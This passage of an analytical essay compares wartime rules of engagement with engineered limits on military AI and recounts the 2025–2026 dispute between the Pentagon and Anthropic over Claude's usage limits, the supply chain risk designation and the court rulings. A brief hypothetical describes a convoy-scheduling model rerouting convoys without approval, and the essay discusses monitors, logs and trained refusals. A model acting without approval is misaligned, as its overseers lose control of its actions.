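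The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which required the department, renamed the Department of War by his administration, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 13 August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. It is unclear whether the department has issued an update since. The notification law also covers any successor to the directive, but if the new version required fewer reviews, officials would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices.

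### Caution and intent

*Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The prospect of a presidential inquiry, one likely cause of the refusals in Afghanistan, won't make a program that measures distances refuse a strike.

But somebody chooses the distance, and that person can be blamed. If an engineer sets it at 100 metres and then learns that a bomb killed a family at 110, he has good reason to choose 200 in the next version. The new distance then applies to every unit that uses the software, and a platoon leader can't get it reduced by arguing over the radio.

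The Pentagon has tried to discourage excessive caution in both its machines and its officials. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on drone defences. The memorandum requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation, and requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Like Petraeus's ban on added restrictions, it did not change the rules on using force, but tried to stop officials from making them stricter in practice.

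Machines are worse than soldiers at following the commander's intent, which McChrystal relied on for situations he could not foresee. If the families in a village left their homes to shelter in a grain store, a program with a map of houses would protect the empty compounds and allow a strike on the store. A soldier who had seen the families go in and knew what the restriction was for would hold his fire. An AI model that works with language might also treat the store as a home, but only if someone had told it the families were there.

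Knowing a rule's purpose can also help people get around it. A soldier who believes a compound is empty may decide that the restriction serves no purpose there, and he may be wrong. Petraeus's clause on ruined buildings guarded against a version of this reasoning. A program applies the restrictions on its map regardless of what anyone believes about the compound, which could save a family that everyone had overlooked.

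### How a change spreads and who can see it

A new setting can reach every unit at the next software update. Suppose headquarters means to reduce the minimum distance from 100 metres to 80, and a clerk types 8. If this were a written order, at least one of the twenty battalion staffs reading it would probably call to check the figure, but a software update could have all twenty battalions working to 8 metres before anyone noticed.

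The same speed helps a commander who wants to tighten a limit. After an attack like the one at Garani, he could double the distance everywhere overnight instead of spending months persuading his officers that he meant it.

A Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct dangerous behaviour quickly. The same capability probably also lets them remove the weapon's limits quickly. The directive calls for protection against tampering, but that is meant to stop unauthorised people, and wartime loosening usually comes from people with authority.

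A trained refusal takes longer to remove than a rule of engagement, but this protects the limit less if another model is available. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the June memorandum calls for the rapid adoption of advanced models from several suppliers. With several models already approved, a headquarters could switch from one that refuses to one that doesn't, without retraining either.

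Changes to software can leave better evidence than changes to an officer's habits. A log can record the old and new values, the time of the change and the account that made it. No such record exists of the conditions that brigades and battalions added to McChrystal's directive. Pentagon policy already includes some of the habits needed for good records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules in force since 8 September 2026, a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record which models and versions they used.

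Even a complete log may not show who had the right to make a change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can write software that sets what an AI agent can reach, but that this does not settle what authority the agent acts under. In the compound example, the log might show that a contractor's account shortened the distance at 2.14 in the morning, but not whether a general had told the contractor to do it.

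Someone also has to read the log. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the office responsible for teaching staff the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

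Written policy can also change without the public knowing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not announce. The doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, but it does not authorise such systems now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions.

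A limit that looks engineered may be only an order. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to attack. The article notes that some weapons could already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy prevent it. A military might need only to change its instructions to operators to loosen the limit on such a weapon.

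### Predictions that could fail

If engineered limits resemble rules of engagement closely enough, the history of those rules should predict what happens to the limits in a long war.

A military under wartime pressure will probably drop limits stricter than the law before it drops limits that carry out a legal duty. In a January 2017 memorandum, Trump asked for changes to restrictions that were stricter than international law required, and officials can drop such restrictions without having to defend breaking the law. In targeting software, a military would remove an extra margin around houses before it removed hospitals from the list of protected sites. Testing this prediction requires knowing why each setting exists, and a single distance can both meet a legal duty and add extra protection, because the law also requires feasible precautions.

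Pressure to loosen engineered limits is likely to follow losses among friendly forces, whatever caused them. Critics kept citing Ganjgal against the directive even after investigators had blamed the losses there on absent officers. A machine's log could weaken this pattern by showing within hours whether the software had blocked a strike. The prediction would be wrong if complaints came only from units whose logs recorded a block, or if heavy losses repeatedly, and not just once, led to no demands for looser limits.

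Officials will probably loosen limits by delegation, exception or replacement more often than by open repeal. Trump's reclassification of parts of Yemen and Somalia in 2017 fits this pattern, but Mattis's removal of the proximity requirement is a clear counterexample. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo stating that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the laws that the planned command needs. The memo concerns the powers of a new headquarters, so it is only weak evidence about limits on weapons.

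If wartime pressure loosens the limits on military AI mainly through quiet exceptions, there should be more waivers, more approvals at lower levels and more switching between models while the published limits stay in place. This prediction would be wrong if most of the recorded changes were open repeals. The record would have to include waiver notices and software logs, because outsiders hear about open repeals more often than about quiet exceptions.

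A limit should last longer if commanders believe it helps them win. Petraeus kept the restrictions on bombing houses because he believed they did, and Mattis dropped a rule that he thought was helping the Taliban. A setting that stops a gun from firing at friendly aircraft should therefore outlast one that exists only to spare enemy civilians. This prediction would be wrong if commanders gave up both kinds equally readily, or if they kept a humanitarian limit that put their troops at a disadvantage through years of heavy losses. To test it, researchers would need to record what commanders thought of each limit before any decision to remove it, since an officer who has just removed one is likely to say that it never had any military use.

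Comparing the four forms also suggests that when a parameter and a trained refusal both get in the way, armed forces will change the parameter first, and will replace the model rather than wait for its developer to retrain it. The history of written orders offers no basis for this prediction. It would be wrong if armed forces left an unpopular parameter unchanged for months while a developer retrained a model. The reason for it would also disappear if retraining became as quick and reliable as editing a settings file.

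## The dispute over usage limits on military AI models, 2025 to 2026

The closest case so far of official pressure on a limit in military AI is a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some suppliers had already loosened their terms without an ultimatum. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. This was a mild form of the argument against keeping limits that rivals do not share.

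Anthropic had also loosened its terms. Judge Rita Lin found that by January 2026 the company's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is the fullest public account of the dispute.

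### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. In a subsection calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The strategy also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", according to passages quoted in Albergotti (2026), *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*.

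Alignment here means how far a model does what the people responsible for it intend. Suppose a model that schedules supply convoys sometimes reroutes one without approval, and six more months of work would make this rarer. Under Hegseth's ranking, the department should normally start using the model now and accept the occasional lost convoy.

Hegseth could have demanded the contract clause without treating delay as the greater danger. A government that won't let a supplier limit its weapons can still set strict limits itself, as McChrystal did for air strikes. Hegseth's ranking of the risks also gave officials a reason to cut short the testing that would show which limits a model needs.

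When Hegseth announced the strategy, he complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A person familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that Hegseth meant Anthropic.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The department had asked Anthropic for the clause before Hegseth made it general policy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new portal for the department's staff and contractors, and the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

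Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He told the department that his proposals came from knowing how these particular models fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

Amodei thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold travel records, location data and social media posts for a million people, but its analysts might have time to study only a few hundred of them closely. A model could write a profile of every person from the same data, even though Congress had never considered whether to allow this.

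Anthropic also argued that giving up the two limits would contradict the values on which its founders had built the company. A limit based on reliability should lapse once the models are good enough, but one based on values may not, so the department had some reason to doubt that better test results would ever resolve the dispute.

Pentagon officials told Albergotti that a supplier should not make the final decision on how the military uses AI, just as it does not for other technology or weapons the department buys. Amodei is unelected, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can question his defence secretary, so the argument is serious even for someone who thinks both of Anthropic's limits are wise.

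Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had described an exception to one of the limits. To use it, he said, the military would have to call the company for permission in real time. When McChrystal's troops wanted an air strike, their own headquarters could refuse it, but they never needed a private company's permission.

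The two sides also disagreed about a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length, says that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The contractor was Palantir, a data company. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin noted that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the use, and that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

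### From the ultimatum to the search for other suppliers

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

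Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the department's proposed compromise came with legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. He wrote that the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

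Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

Several civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days, but the six-month phase-out effectively exempted the military, which needed it most. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that cites CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This suggests that the department did not expect Claude to fail at any moment. It doesn't prove the designation was insincere, because removing software during a war could be more dangerous than keeping it.

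Replacing Claude took longer than six months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. The work done through Palantir had moved months earlier. Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models first developed by Elon Musk's xAI joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal on 31 August.

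OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". He had just lost the work to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about what OpenAI had accepted.

### Two courts, two explanations

The department had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges, who weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the department obtains AI "during an active military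 conflict". The war therefore helped keep Anthropic out while the case went on, whatever part it had played in the original decision.

The final rulings came a month apart.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | A 2018 supply chain law, which covers manipulation by "any person" |
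| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No, because it had openly enforced its terms and sabotaged nothing | Yes, because it could change what Claude does, whatever its motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation is void | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

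The courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes are worded differently. They also disagreed about the facts, and two of those disagreements affect how much the case can show about limits on machines.

Part of the dispute was about whether Anthropic's limits were built into the model. Judge Lin found that the policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

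Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that these restrictions had already stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. In his view, because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

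There is little evidence of past refusals. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly raised a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, where the commercial version of Claude declined some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery.

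Katsas's concern about future versions is harder to dismiss. The department can't use the same version for ever (the court's phrase was "trapped in amber"), and Anthropic trains each new one. The department tests new versions before it uses them, but tests can miss a rare refusal. If a model declines one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a tester who sends 300 such requests has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no refusals.

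But the same is true of every other supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". The remaining issue was whether the company could be trusted.

Both judges may be right about the limits. According to Lin's evidence, nothing in the Pentagon's version of Claude enforced the two disputed restrictions. Anthropic could have built enforcement into the next version, and its stated values gave it a reason to try, although it had offered instead to help the department move to another supplier.

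The ruling matters beyond Anthropic because of how the majority read "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that training restrictions into a model now counts as manipulating it, even if the developer does so openly and in good faith. The article warns that the same reasoning could make a software company a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive acts, and that the majority had left Anthropic's successor to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

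A supplier that trains refusals into a model on its own initiative now takes a legal risk that it might not take with a written usage policy alone, though the department penalised Anthropic for its written policy too. Refusals that the military orders would not raise this problem.

### Why the department punished Anthropic

The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin found that the same usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and had only praise for Claude's performance. Nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. According to Michael's memorandum, the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in public. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any retaliation, and that the department acted only after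 the company refused the clause.

If Lin is right, the punishment is poor evidence about limits, because a company that kept the same restrictions and said nothing might not have been punished. The demand for the clause is better evidence, because it came months before the public quarrel and both courts accept that the department made it.

### Contractors, former officials and Congress

Whatever the motive, the measures gave other companies reason to worry. Trade associations told Judge Lin that they had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that the associations' members might have to rebuild products containing Claude. Even after the appeal ruling, contractors can't be sure how far the ban reaches. It applies to work done "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, which may or may not include using an accounting program that runs on Claude.

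On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the security rationale was a pretext, since the department had announced the penalty on social media before it produced any justification (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They added that the department had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully.

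That last point is a little unfair to the department, which had asked for a general clause without naming either use. But it does expose a weakness in the clause. "Any lawful use" doesn't resolve disagreements about what the law allows, which the department would usually decide.

A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief supporting the department in November (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided.

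Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans are much wider than the two Anthropic had insisted on, and most contractors would find them much harder to work with.

Congress could settle the dispute by deciding which uses are lawful, but so far it has leaned towards disclosure. One law requires the department to report waivers of its autonomous weapons review, without banning any weapon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports might give lawmakers better evidence about reliability, but would leave open whether the military may use a model for mass surveillance.

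### How the predictions fared

The history of rules of engagement suggests that a military will give up limits stricter than the law before it gives up legal duties. The Pentagon's clause fits this pattern because it removes every restriction except the law. But it is weak evidence, since no government is likely to ask a supplier in writing for permission to break the law, and nobody in the dispute had to choose between a legal duty and a voluntary limit that were equally inconvenient.

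Pressure to loosen limits was also expected to follow losses among friendly forces, but in this dispute it came without any. Trump and Hegseth both wrote that Anthropic was endangering American lives, but neither named an operation in which Claude's limits had hurt anyone. The prediction could still hold in a war that goes badly. The dispute shows that officials may also attack a limit because of harm they expect from it, long before there are casualties.

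The prediction that limits give way more often through exceptions, delegation or replacement than through open repeal was only moderately accurate. Anthropic never repealed its two restrictions, and the department got around them by changing suppliers. But this happened in public. Hegseth published his demand, and Trump announced the ban and, in a June memorandum, told agencies to treat other such companies the same way. And Google's change in 2025 was an open repeal, though by a company rather than an army.

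Limits should last longer when commanders think they help them win. Hegseth evidently thought these two restrictions did not, and he said so in January, before he made the decision, so he did not invent the reason afterwards. But he is a politician, and little is known about what officers in the field thought of the restrictions. The dispute also involved no limit that the department valued, so it is impossible to say whether the department would have treated such a limit more gently.

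The comparison between kinds of limit also led to the prediction that armed forces would change a software setting before a trained refusal, and would replace a model rather than wait for its developer to retrain it. The first part went untested because no software setting was in dispute. The department did replace the model, but it needed more than six months, and a supplier can often retrain a model faster than that. Switching is quick only if another model is already approved and connected to the same systems, and none was when the Pentagon relied on Claude alone.

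### Who set the limits, and what the war had to do with it

Officials may have objected more to Anthropic setting limits than to the limits themselves. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael celebrated, saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". A general who set the same two limits would not provoke this complaint, because he would take no power away from the chain of command.

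Some evidence for this reading comes from the Iran war. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools there and said that humans made the final decisions. If that is accurate, the department was keeping a person in charge of attacks, much as Anthropic wanted, while refusing to promise a supplier that it always would. The pressure on a commander's own limits may therefore be weaker than the dispute suggests. It could also be stronger, because a superior can overrule a commander within hours, whereas Anthropic could refuse and go to court.

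The department demanded the clause in autumn 2025, before the Maduro operation and months before the war with Iran, so combat can't have started the pressure. Fighting may have made the dispute worse, since Michael listed the question about Claude's use "during a time of active military operations" among the reasons he no longer trusted the company. The ultimatum came four days before the bombing of Iran began, and officials planning a war had an obvious reason to want the matter settled. But neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned Iran when they announced the ban.
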